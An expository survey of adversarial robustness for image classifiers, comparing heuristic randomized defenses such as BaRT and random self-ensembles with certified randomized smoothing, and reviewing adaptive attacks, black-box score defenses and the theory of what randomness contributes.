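# Heuristic randomized defenses and certified randomized smoothing

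## Adversarial perturbations and two kinds of robustness claim

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In the usual case, changes too small for a person to notice make an image classifier mislabel a photograph that it had labeled correctly. Such inputs are a security concern for systems such as malware filters, and they also test a model's worst-case behavior. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) illustrates worst-case testing with a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but a deliberate search may well find it.

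Many proposed defenses add randomness to the model. A heuristic randomized defense uses random noise or random transformations, and the only evidence that it works is that the attacks tried on it have failed. Randomized smoothing can look almost the same in operation. It also adds noise, but it takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, and a proof shows that no perturbation within a stated size changes the winning class.

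### What the attacker may do

A threat model sets out the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a specific one (a targeted attack). Researchers usually define capabilities by limiting the size of the perturbation, which they measure with one of three norms. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The ℓ0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, counts the coordinates that change. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gives a sticker in a car camera's field of view as an example of a small ℓ0 attack.

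With pixel values running from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 change of 1.0 can move one pixel through its full range of 255 levels, ten pixels by 80 levels, 100 by 25, or 1,000 by 8, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A robustness figure means little without its norm and the size of the images, because the norms do not convert into one another at a fixed rate. For example, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value in the image by up to 8 levels. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values, so a change within that limit can have an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, compared with about 12 for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels.

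Norm limits are a simplification, since a real attacker need not keep to them. Carlini and colleagues still defend using them because a model that is not robust to norm-bounded changes will almost certainly not be robust to realistic attacks, though they accept that the reverse does not follow. They also insist that an attack counts as breaking a defense only if it stays within the defense's stated limits.

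The convention for what the attacker knows comes from cryptography. The attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defense (the "white-box" setting), and the defender may withhold only a small secret that is easy to replace and impossible to extract. Fresh random draws at classification time qualify if their distribution is public, but a single random vector that the defender adds to every output does not, because anyone can recover it by comparing observed with expected outputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) follows the same rule for randomized defenses, assuming that the attacker knows the noise distribution but not the draws.

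### How researchers search for adversarial examples

Within a threat model, an attack is an optimization problem. The attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that raises the model's loss L the most, where L measures how far the output is from the true label y. For a neural network this function has many separate peaks, and computing the highest one exactly is usually intractable. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the common approximation. In the ℓ∞ form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each step is

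xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y) ) )

For each coordinate, the sign of the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which the loss rises. The attack ignores the gradient's magnitude and moves each coordinate by a small step α in that direction. The projection Π then brings the result back inside the permitted region around the original image. The attack repeats this k times, often from several random starting points.

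Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but conceded that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

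Randomness gets in the way of this procedure. If the model draws new noise at every query, each gradient belongs to a slightly different function, and a step that raises the loss under one draw may lower it under the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with the problem by averaging. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) devised it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* for another purpose, namely physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. Their best-known product is a 3D-printed turtle. Across 100 photographs of it, the classifier answered "rifle" in 82 and a kind of turtle in only 2. The method rests on the fact that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so that an attacker can estimate it by sampling. Combined with PGD, it becomes

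xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( (1/m) Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(fⱼ(xₜ), y) ) ),  j = 1, …, m

where fⱼ is the model under the j-th random draw. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, measure the strength of such an attack by its total number of gradient computations, k × m. Ten steps with five draws each thus cost as much as fifty steps with one draw. The totals can grow large. When Lecuyer and colleagues attacked their own defense with a related method, they averaged over 20 draws at each of 100 steps and repeated the whole run nine times to tune a parameter, which comes to 18,000 gradients per image.

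The attacker does not need to guess the defender's next random draw, because a perturbation that misleads the model under most sampled draws will probably mislead it under a new one. Carlini and colleagues therefore warn that a defense with a vast number of possible random choices may not be correspondingly harder to attack.

### One draw, many draws and exact probabilities

The phrase "the randomized model" can refer to three different things, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others. Call the ordinary model that classifies each noisy copy the base classifier, f. The simplest randomized model answers from a single draw: it adds noise once, runs f once and reports the label. A voting model runs f on n noisy copies and reports the most frequent label. The ideal smoothed classifier g involves no sampling at all. Its definition is

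g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P( f(x + z) = c ),  z ~ N(0, σ²I)

where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Although noise appears in the definition, g is a fixed function of x and always gives the same answer to the same input.

Suppose f gives a perturbed image the right label with probability 0.6 under the noise, and there is only one other label. The single-draw model errs on 40% of queries, a vote over 101 draws errs on about 2%, and the ideal classifier g never errs. If the attacker pushes the probability of the right label down to 0.4, the order reverses. The single-draw model is still right on 40% of queries, but the vote is right on only about 2%, and g is never right.

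In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017) compared the accuracy of their noisy network with 50 noise draws and with one. Using 50 draws gave about 8 percentage points more accuracy under weaker attacks, but a single draw did better once the average distortion exceeded 0.93. The researchers conjectured that by then most of the noisy copies were wrong, while an individual copy could still be right by chance.

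The smoothing theorem concerns the smoothed classifier g, which is defined by probabilities that nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. Any working system therefore estimates them from a finite number of votes. Lecuyer and colleagues likewise distinguish the exact expected score of each class from its Monte Carlo estimate, the average over a finite number of random draws. Their guarantee would be deterministic with the exact score, but with the estimate it has a failure probability, which more draws can make arbitrarily small. This uncertainty comes from sampling and does not depend on how clever the attacker is.

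### Ceilings and floors

The quantity of interest is the true robust accuracy at size r: the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that no perturbation of size r or less can turn into errors. In most cases one can only bound it. An attack bounds it from above. Each adversarial example that the attack finds proves that one input is not robust, but where the attack finds nothing, the input may be robust or the search may have been poor. Empirical robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly after a given attack, is therefore a ceiling, and a better attack can lower it. A certificate, i.e., a proof that no perturbation within a given size changes the prediction, works from the other side. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified at that size, is a floor, and no future attack within the threat model can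 push the true value below it. In short,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out that one successful attack is enough to show that a defense can be bypassed, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Their own attacks fully or partly circumvented seven of the nine defenses they examined.

A defended classifier that Lecuyer and colleagues built for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, illustrates both bounds. It labeled 68.3% of unperturbed test images correctly, against 77.5% for the undefended original, and its certified accuracy was 59% for ℓ2 perturbations smaller than 0.09. At that size the true robust accuracy must lie between 59% and 68.3%, sampling error aside. At a size of 0.5, accuracy under their own attack was still above 60%. Unlike the certified figure, this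 result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack might lower it by an unknown amount.

A certificate gives a lower bound on robustness, and only for the particular inputs that someone has checked, in one norm, up to one radius. It establishes that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. The bound may also be far below the true robustness. Carlini and colleagues observed in 2019 that the best heuristic defenses often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude greater than anything provable. Part of that gap could be real robustness that the proofs of the time were too weak to capture, and the rest could be due to attacks that nobody had yet found. The comparison alone cannot separate the two.

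### Noise voting before and after the first proof

The core operation of randomized smoothing was used as a defense before anyone proved its robustness guarantee. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) took adversarial versions of a zero from MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and sampled 10,000 random points from a small hypercube around each. For most of these examples, the network labeled most of the sampled points "0", because the examples lay just across a decision boundary from the correct region. Their defense therefore samples points in the hypercube around an input, classifies each one, and takes a majority vote. Cao and Gong chose the largest hypercube that did not reduce accuracy on ordinary validation images.

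Strong targeted attacks that had succeeded every time on the plain network succeeded against the vote less than 20% of the time on MNIST and less than 7% on CIFAR-10. But the attacker computed each perturbation against the plain network and then tried it on the vote. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change stop just past the boundary, where a vote over neighboring points is most likely to restore the right answer. When Cao and Gong doubled the perturbations, the success rate on MNIST rose to as much as 64%. *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) describes a stronger attack called OptMargin, which looks for an image that the network misclassifies at several nearby points at once. According to the survey *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the resulting examples evade the region-based vote.

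The random self-ensemble of Liu and colleagues adds Gaussian noise before every convolution layer, during both training and testing, and averages the output probabilities over several runs. About ten runs gave most of the benefit. Training with the noise was essential, because adding it only at test time reduced accuracy to about 20% even without an attack. On CIFAR-10, under an attack that accounted for the randomization, the ensemble was 86% accurate, compared with 9% for the undefended network. A stronger setting of the same attack reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 35%. Liu and colleagues also argued mathematically that training with noise penalizes functions whose loss changes steeply with the input. But the argument uses a small-noise approximation and assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have, and it gives no radius within which the prediction for a particular image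 is guaranteed. Their evidence for robustness is accuracy under the attacks they tried, which is only an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack.

Two months later Lecuyer and colleagues released PixelDP, which also averages a noisy network's scores but comes with a proof of robustness. They borrowed the proof from differential privacy, a framework for answering queries about a database so that changing one record can shift the probabilities of the possible answers only by a bounded amount. With pixels in place of records, the same bound limits how far any small perturbation can move each class's average score, so no such perturbation can overturn a large enough lead for the top class. At the privacy settings of their test networks and the attack size each was built for, the top score must exceed 0.19 plus about 7.4 times the runner-up's score. With only two classes, the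 top class needs an average score above 0.90.

The argument does not depend on any particular attack, because the bound covers every perturbation of the permitted size, whether or not anyone could find it and however many draws an attacker averages over. PixelDP also settled some design questions that earlier systems had answered by trial and error. The noise must be proportional to how much the preceding layers can amplify a change in the input, and one noise layer is enough because later computation cannot undo the guarantee. Lecuyer and colleagues described their contribution as moving randomization from the "best-effort" defenses to the certified ones. However, the privacy bound was loose and certified much smaller radii than the method could support. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues replaced it with a tight bound for Gaussian noise and named the technique randomized smoothing.

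## Attack experiments on defenses that randomize the input or the network

The region-based vote and the random self-ensemble belong to a family of heuristic defenses, many of them published between 2017 and 2019. Their designers expected that an attacker who could not predict the next random draw could not compute a useful gradient. When other researchers built attacks specifically for these defenses, the measured robustness usually collapsed. The same defense could look strong or nearly worthless depending on the attack's number of steps, step size, number of draws averaged and loss function.

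### Four defenses and their first evaluations

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, randomly resize and pad each image before an ordinary network classifies it. Their defense came second in the adversarial robustness competition at NeurIPS 2017. However, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, point out that the evaluation left out attackers with full knowledge of the transformations.

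In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018) tested several image transformations as defenses, including random cropping, JPEG compression and "quilting", which rebuilds the image from small patches of clean images. They attributed the strength of their defenses to randomness and to the lack of a usable gradient in some transformations.

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) randomized the network in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*. At each layer, their method keeps a random subset of the activations (the network's intermediate values), favoring larger ones, and scales up those it keeps to compensate for those it drops. They reported higher accuracy under attack, even for networks that were already trained.

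The most elaborate of the four is the *Barrage of Random Transforms*, or BaRT, by Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019). *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes BaRT as drawing on ten groups of image transformations, such as JPEG compression, swirling, noise, zooming, color changes and denoising. For every query, it randomly picks the transformations, their order and their parameters. Choosing k of n transformations in order gives n!/(n−k)! possible sequences, or about 6.4 million for five of 25, before counting the parameters. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents this number as the main difficulty for an attacker, who cannot prepare for every sequence.

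Raff and colleagues claimed robust accuracy 24 times better than that of adversarial training, the standard method of training a network on adversarial examples. Their evaluation was more demanding than earlier ones and included an attack that combined EOT with approximate gradients for the transformations that had none. But it covered only ImageNet and did not test attackers who could see only the model's outputs.

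### The first adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack takes the design of the defense into account. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT to handle the randomness. They devised a second technique, backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), for transformations without a usable gradient. BPDA runs the real transformation when it computes the model's output, but substitutes a smooth function that behaves similarly when it works backward through the model to compute the gradient.

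Gao and colleagues repeated these attacks with the official code and report success rates of 100% against the defenses of Xie, Guo and Dhillon. The attacks took a lot of computation. They averaged gradients over 30 random draws at each of 1,000 steps against Xie's and Guo's defenses, or 30,000 gradients per image, and used 5,000 gradients per image against Dhillon's activation pruning.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that several newer randomized defenses were also ineffective. According to Gao and colleagues, the designers of these defenses had run attacks weaker than they realized.

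### Whether the attack needs averaging

Athalye's and Tramèr's groups attributed their attacks' success to EOT, which they said supplies the correct gradient of a random model. Gao and colleagues were the first to test whether the attacks would have failed without EOT. They took one draw per step and adjusted only the number and size of the steps. They tested the three defenses from 2018 and two others that Tramèr's group had broken, one by Xiao and colleagues and one by Roth and colleagues.

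| Defense | With EOT: steps × draws | Success | Without EOT: steps | Step size relative to the EOT attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 1/100 | 99.0% |
| Xie | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | same | 100% |
| Dhillon | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | same | 100% |
| Xiao | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | about 1/25 | 98.4% |
| Roth | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 1/2 | 96.1% |

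None of the attacks without expectation over transformation (EOT) computed more gradients than the corresponding attack with EOT. One broke Xie's random resizing with 200 gradients per image, 150 times fewer than the original attack used, and another broke activation pruning without any adjustment.

Gao and colleagues attribute this to averaging that occurs in any iterative attack. When the steps are small, the image barely changes between them, so successive gradients are nearly repeated samples at a single point, and their random errors largely cancel over many steps. A test with random rotation showed the same effect with the total fixed at 50 gradients. The defense rotated each of 1,000 ImageNet images by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. Attacks using ten steps with five draws each and attacks using 50 steps with one draw each both succeeded on 100% of the images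 when untargeted and 99.0% when targeted.

The result changes when the noise is strong. Gao and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, on the smoothed ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, which predicted by majority vote over 500 noisy copies of each image. At a noise level of σ = 0.25, PGD without EOT performed well if it ran for more steps. At σ = 0.5, EOT helped even with the same number of gradient computations. Attacks with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded on 40.3% of images, against 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each. These successes do not contradict the models' certificates, because the ℓ∞ limit allows changes with an ℓ2 norm far larger than the radii that Cohen and colleagues certified.

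The disagreement largely reflects how much randomness each defense contains. EOT was unnecessary against the five defenses in the table, but it mattered once the noise was strong enough to make single gradients unreliable. Gao and colleagues recommend that evaluators tune an ordinary attack first and add more elaborate techniques only afterward. Otherwise, a success with EOT alone can suggest that the defense at least stops weaker attackers, which was false for these five. They also argue that training a model to cope with the randomness removes much of the protection, a result the next section discusses.

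### The re-evaluation of BaRT

BaRT remained unbroken for three years. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt it with help from its designers, who could not release their code or trained models. The new study first examined the approximate gradients used in the original evaluation. Raff and colleagues had trained a small neural network to approximate each transformation and had computed gradients through these networks. Sitawarin and colleagues compared this BPDA attack with one that used exact gradients wherever they existed. The exact-gradient attack was far stronger, and BPDA was weaker even than a naive attack that ignored the transformations when computing the gradient.

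They suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of the imitating networks depended only on input pixels within a distance of about 11, so the networks could not reproduce a crop, which moves pixels much farther. The networks had also trained on unmodified images, but during the attack they received images that other transformations had already altered. And because the gradient passes through a chain of transformations, one bad approximation can make the whole gradient inaccurate.

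Sitawarin and colleagues then tested whether a better choice of transformations would make the approach work. They restricted the defense to transformations with usable gradients, tuned the parameters by an automated search, and averaged the class probabilities over many random draws. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this defense kept 70% accuracy under the standard EOT attack but 6% under their new attack. These figures are for their tuned defense, not BaRT as published, although Gao and colleagues credit the same work with breaking BaRT.

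Both attacks averaged over random draws. One difference lay in what they averaged. The standard attack computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses:

(1/m) Σⱼ L( f(tⱼ(x)), y )

where tⱼ is the j-th random transformation. The new attack averages the network's raw class scores first, which gives a vector z̄, and then maximizes the lead of the best wrong class over the right one:

max_{k≠y} z̄ₖ − z̄ᵧ

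Sitawarin and colleagues found that gradients of the second quantity varied much less from draw to draw, and across the losses they tried, attacks tended to be stronger when the variance was lower. They made two further changes to the attack. They gave less weight to gradients that pass through certain blocks of the network, which made the perturbations work better on unseen draws, and they used an optimizer that accumulates several running averages of past gradients. Removing any of the three components weakened the attack.

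AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, did worse than the plain EOT baseline. It usually stops attacking an image at the first misclassification, which is sensible against a fixed model, but a random model may have misclassified the image because of a lucky draw. Sitawarin and colleagues scored each adversarial image on ten fresh runs of the defense and averaged the results. They note that one could instead count an image as broken if the defense misclassifies it at least once in a given number of tries. An attacker who can try again needs only one misclassification, so a published accuracy also depends on the scoring rule.

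### Why no attack budget settles the matter

Suppose an evaluator responds to all this by averaging over more draws. The expected squared error of an estimated gradient ĝ has two parts:

E‖ĝ − g‖² = ‖b‖² + v/m

Here g is the true gradient of the expected loss, b is any systematic error, v is the variance of a single draw and m is the number of draws. Averaging reduces only the second term. The poor imitations in the BaRT evaluation contributed to the first, so the average would have converged on the wrong direction regardless of the number of draws. If the attack follows an unsuitable loss, even an exact gradient estimate can lead to a poor perturbation. Even with an exact gradient of the right loss, PGD is still a local search over a function with many peaks.

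The attack by Sitawarin and colleagues needed over 1,000 steps before the defense's accuracy began to level off, whereas ten steps come close to the final accuracy for many ordinary networks. Someone who stopped after the usual number of steps would have mistaken the attack's slow progress for robustness. Even running the attack until accuracy levels off does not establish the worst case, because a different loss function may lower accuracy further.

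A defense from 2026 shows that the problem persists. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, built an image classifier whose units behave like coupled oscillators and begin each run in random states. On CIFAR-10 it labels 86.81% of unperturbed images correctly. The researchers attacked it with PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, using five draws per step and five random restarts:

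| PGD steps | Gradients per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 79.80% |
| 20 | 500 | 77.90% |
| 50 | 1,250 | 76.51% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 76.10% |

Habibi and colleagues take the steady decline as evidence that the gradients are informative. This is reasonable, since an attack with useless gradients would gain little from extra steps. But the decline also means the ten-step figure was too high, and the table does not show where the decline would end. Their headline figure, 76.63%, comes from a version of AutoAttack for random models, with 20 draws per gradient.

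A simpler attack lowered accuracy more than any of these. Habibi and colleagues computed adversarial images on an ordinary ResNet-50 and ran them through the oscillator network, whose accuracy fell to 70.59%. This transfer attack used neither the defended model's gradients nor any averaging over its randomness. The direct attacks, which took more computation, had therefore missed adversarial examples within the same limit, and the best available upper bound on the network's accuracy under attack is about 71% rather than 77%. The researchers accept that their main figure is not a worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce it further.

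### Attackers who see only the scores

The argument for randomness is stronger when the attacker cannot access the model's weights. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a summary of their work for a wider audience, Gao and colleagues conclude that random pre-processing hinders black-box attackers, who can only send inputs and read outputs. They found no evidence that it works against attackers who know the model. They make an exception for randomized smoothing because it provides a certificate.

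A score-based attack uses the confidence scores that many online services return. The attacker tries to lower the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Square Attack, one of the strongest methods of this kind, applies a random square-shaped change, queries the model and keeps the change if the margin falls. Noise in the scores makes some of these decisions wrong. Averaging k repeated queries reduces the typical size of the noise only by a factor of √k, and each query costs money or raises the risk of detection.

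Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply all the logits, the raw scores before their conversion to probabilities, by one random positive number m at each query. If two classes have probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, the ratio between them becomes

pᵢ′ / pⱼ′ = ( pᵢ / pⱼ )ᵐ

The ranking of the classes, and so the predicted label, stays the same while the margin varies randomly. With m drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1,000, Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 network fell from 100% to 43%, at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Accuracy on ordinary images did not change, whereas defenses that add noise to the input or to the network's internal features usually reduce accuracy somewhat.

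Averaging over repeated queries restores much of the attack's success rate. With m between 0.5 and 10, the attack succeeded on 40% of images with one query per candidate, 55% with ten and, on a smaller sample of images, 74% with 100. With the wider range of m, up to 1,000, it succeeded on 43% with ten queries and 73% with 100. Dashtbani and colleagues also report that raising the query budget from 5,000 to 10,000 added only about two percentage points, which they take as a sign of genuine robustness. But that test used an attack that does not average, so it shows only that this attack had stalled. The averaging results show that using queries to average works better.

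Averaging over more queries per candidate can lower the attacker's success rate, because it leaves fewer queries for trying new candidates. Against a defense that adds a little noise to the input, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with 25 queries per candidate and 84% with 100.

The formula for random scaling also points to an attack that needs no averaging. Let z be the vector of logits and consider

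r(x) = ( zᵧ − max_{k≠y} zₖ ) / ( maxₖ zₖ − minₖ zₖ )

Multiplying every logit by m scales the numerator and denominator of r equally, so r is the same for every random draw. It changes sign exactly where the predicted label changes. In Dashtbani and colleagues' threat model, the service returns the scaled logits, so an attacker could compute r from a single query. Their averaging attack does not use this. They state that the defense has no certified guarantee and has limited effect on attacks that use only the predicted label.

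Other defenses distort the scores according to a fixed rule. An earlier one, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), bends the margin into a wave, so that in places a real improvement looks like a setback. Dashtbani and colleagues raised the attack success rate against AAA from 46% to 81% by reversing the attack's direction whenever it stopped making progress, but successful attacks then needed about 2,950 queries on average, up from about 115.

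Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, found the same weakness in AAA and designed a replacement that should mislead the attacker in both directions. It divides the range of the margin M into intervals of length τ. Within the interval that starts at b, it reports one of two values:

upper branch: b + hτ + (1 − h)(M − b)
lower branch: b + hτ − h(M − b)

As the true margin rises, the upper value rises and the lower value falls. The choice between them alternates over very narrow bands of M, so the attacker cannot tell whether a lower reported margin means progress.

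Fu and colleagues also prove a bound for a variant that picks the upper branch at random with probability p. If no single step changes the true margin by more than ε, the standard attack succeeds with probability at most p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋, even with unlimited queries. For τ = 6, ε = 1 and p = 0.5, this is about 3%. But the theorem covers only an attacker who queries each candidate once and accepts it whenever the reported margin is lower. The average of the two branches is b + hτ + (p − h)(M − b), which rises with the true margin M at the paper's settings of p = 0.5 and h = 0.3, so an attacker who averages repeated queries can recover the right direction. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the random variant is easier to bypass, and their main version is deterministic. The two versions performed about equally well in their tests, but none of the attacks tested averaged repeated queries.

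Those tests used 1,000 ImageNet images that the networks had classified correctly, a budget of 2,500 queries and four versions of Square Attack. The accuracies for one network, WideResNet-50, were as follows:

| Version of Square Attack | No defense | AAA (wave form) | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Sometimes accepts a worse candidate | 36.4% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
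| Accepts worse candidates less often over time | 58.1% | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| Reverses direction when stuck | 5.9% | 36.8% | 71.9% |

The defense has the highest worst-case accuracy, 60.9%, compared with 36.8% for AAA. But the attack behind the 60.9% was weak. It left the undefended network at 58.1%, while the standard version of the attack had reduced that network to 1.6%. The 60.9% is therefore little evidence of what a capable adaptive attacker could do.

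If a defense changes the scores but preserves the label, any image that fools the undefended network also fools the defended one. The true robust accuracy of the network with Dashed Line Defense is therefore at most 1.6% at this perturbation size, the same upper bound as without it. The defense makes adversarial examples harder to find through score queries but does not remove any. It does not affect an attacker who obtains them from a copy of the model or uses only labels.

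Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, reject randomness, arguing that averaging removes noise but not a fixed bias. Their wrapper alters the returned probabilities so that the gradient an attacker would infer from them points as far as possible from the true one. It keeps the top label and limits the total change in the probabilities. On a CIFAR-10 network, the wrapper reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99% to 31% under an ℓ∞ limit with at most 1,000 queries. The defense must compute gradients for each query and adds about 15% to the running time.

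Javeri and colleagues then tried two adaptive attacks on an ImageNet network. Against gradient confusion, averaging ten queries succeeded on 24% of images and reversing direction on 30%, but plain Square Attack had already succeeded on 34%. The better of the two adaptive attacks reached 36% against random logit scaling and 41% against AAA. Averaging could not have helped against gradient confusion, because a deterministic defense returns the same output for a repeated query, so the extra queries are wasted. The direction-reversing attack was designed for the wave in AAA. The experiment therefore supports the claim that averaging does not remove a fixed bias, but it did not include an attack built to estimate and correct for that bias.

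## Experiments and theory on what randomness itself contributes

Randomized defenses usually combine randomness with other techniques, such as averaging over many noisy copies of an image, denoising it, or training the network on noisy data. Any of these could account for robustness that a defense's designers credit to the randomness. Researchers have tried to separate the effects using models simple enough to solve exactly, experiments that fix a defense's random draws, and game theory.

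### Noise, training and voting in one dimension

Gao and colleagues work out an example in which each input is a single number x. The two classes are equally common, and x is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The best undefended classifier predicts the class from the sign of x. An attacker may shift x by up to ε.

The defense comes in three stages. First, the model adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ to x and outputs the sign of the sum. The mean of 1 imitates how real transformations shift images away from what the network has learned. Training on noisy inputs then compensates by moving the threshold from 0 to 1. Finally, the model takes a majority vote over many noisy copies.

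Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. Writing Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ′(u) for Φ(u/√(1 + σ²)), they obtain

undefended: Φ(1 − ε) / Φ(1)
noise only: [ Φ′(−ε) + Φ′(2 − ε) ] / [ Φ′(0) + Φ′(2) ]
noise and training: Φ′(1 − ε) / Φ′(1)

The noise is symmetric around the new threshold, so a vote over enough copies always agrees with the sign of x. It returns the original classifier, with the original robustness. For σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the formulas give these values:

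| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise only | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise and training | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, training and vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Noise lowers accuracy under attack, as a share of all inputs, from 69.1% to 60.9%. It makes the classifier look more robust by the measure in the last column because that measure leaves out inputs that the noise itself causes the classifier to get wrong, many of which the attacker could have flipped. Training removes about half of this apparent gain, and the vote removes the rest.

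Gao and colleagues' theorem generalizes the example within the same Gaussian setting. As the model becomes more invariant to the noise, by shifting its threshold and voting over more copies, the defense provides strictly less robustness. A classifier F is perfectly invariant to a random transformation t if F(t(x)) = F(x) for every draw of t and every input x. Such a classifier gains no robustness from the transformation, even outside the Gaussian setting, because it gives the same label with and without it, on adversarial inputs too. A defense could escape the trade-off if its randomness disturbed only adversarial inputs, which Gao and colleagues suggest as a direction for future work.

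The argument compares a given model with and without its noise. Training on noisy data changes the neural network itself, so the argument does not imply that such training leaves the network as fragile as before.

Gao and colleagues then looked for the trade-off in real networks. They took a network that was 96.9% accurate on Imagenette and defended it with either up to six of BaRT's transformations or Gaussian noise of σ up to 0.5. The model answered by majority vote over 500 random draws, and attacks were limited to an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255. Fine-tuning on transformed images raised the BaRT model's accuracy on unattacked images above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 or more, targeted attacks almost never worked before fine-tuning, which made them much more successful. The success rate in the untargeted tests excludes images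 that the model misclassified before the attack, so a network that noise has made inaccurate can look robust, as in the one-dimensional example.

### Why a vote can still help a nonlinear model

The vote in the example changes nothing because the boundary is a single point and symmetric noise leaves it in place. A vote also leaves a linear classifier unchanged in any number of dimensions, since most noisy copies fall on the same side of a flat boundary as the original input. Neural networks have curved boundaries, which a vote can move or partly remove.

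Suppose a one-dimensional classifier predicts B between 2.0 and 2.1 and A everywhere else, and the correct label is always A. An input at 1.9 then has an adversarial example 0.1 away. If the noise has σ = 1, a noisy copy of any input lands in the interval with a probability of at most 4%. The majority vote is therefore A everywhere, which removes the adversarial example. Smoothing would also erase the interval if B were the correct label there, which is one way it can reduce accuracy.

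A smoothed classifier can thus be useful without contradicting the theorem. The ideal smoothed classifier g is a different function from the base classifier f, and its robustness comes from the shape of its own decision boundary. Training f on noisy images helps g because f then labels noisy copies of an image more consistently, which gives the winning class a larger share of the vote.

### Attackers who try again

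Randomness can also make a model weaker. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly and needs only one misclassification. If the model is right with probability p on each independent draw, the probability that it is right on all N tries is

p^N

For p = 0.99, this is about 0.37 after 100 tries and 0.00004 after 1,000. The attacker does not need gradients or confidence scores. Repeating the same input does not help against a deterministic model.

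How far accuracy falls over repeated tries depends on how the errors are spread over the inputs. A model with 99% average accuracy drops to 37% after 100 tries if it has a 99% chance of classifying each input correctly on each try, but stays at 99% if it always classifies 99% of the inputs correctly and always misclassifies the rest. Voting brings a model closer to the second case. If the base classifier is right on 60% of draws, a vote over 101 draws has a 2% error rate, which leaves only about a 13% chance of being right on all 100 tries. A vote over 1,001 draws is wrong less than once in a billion votes.

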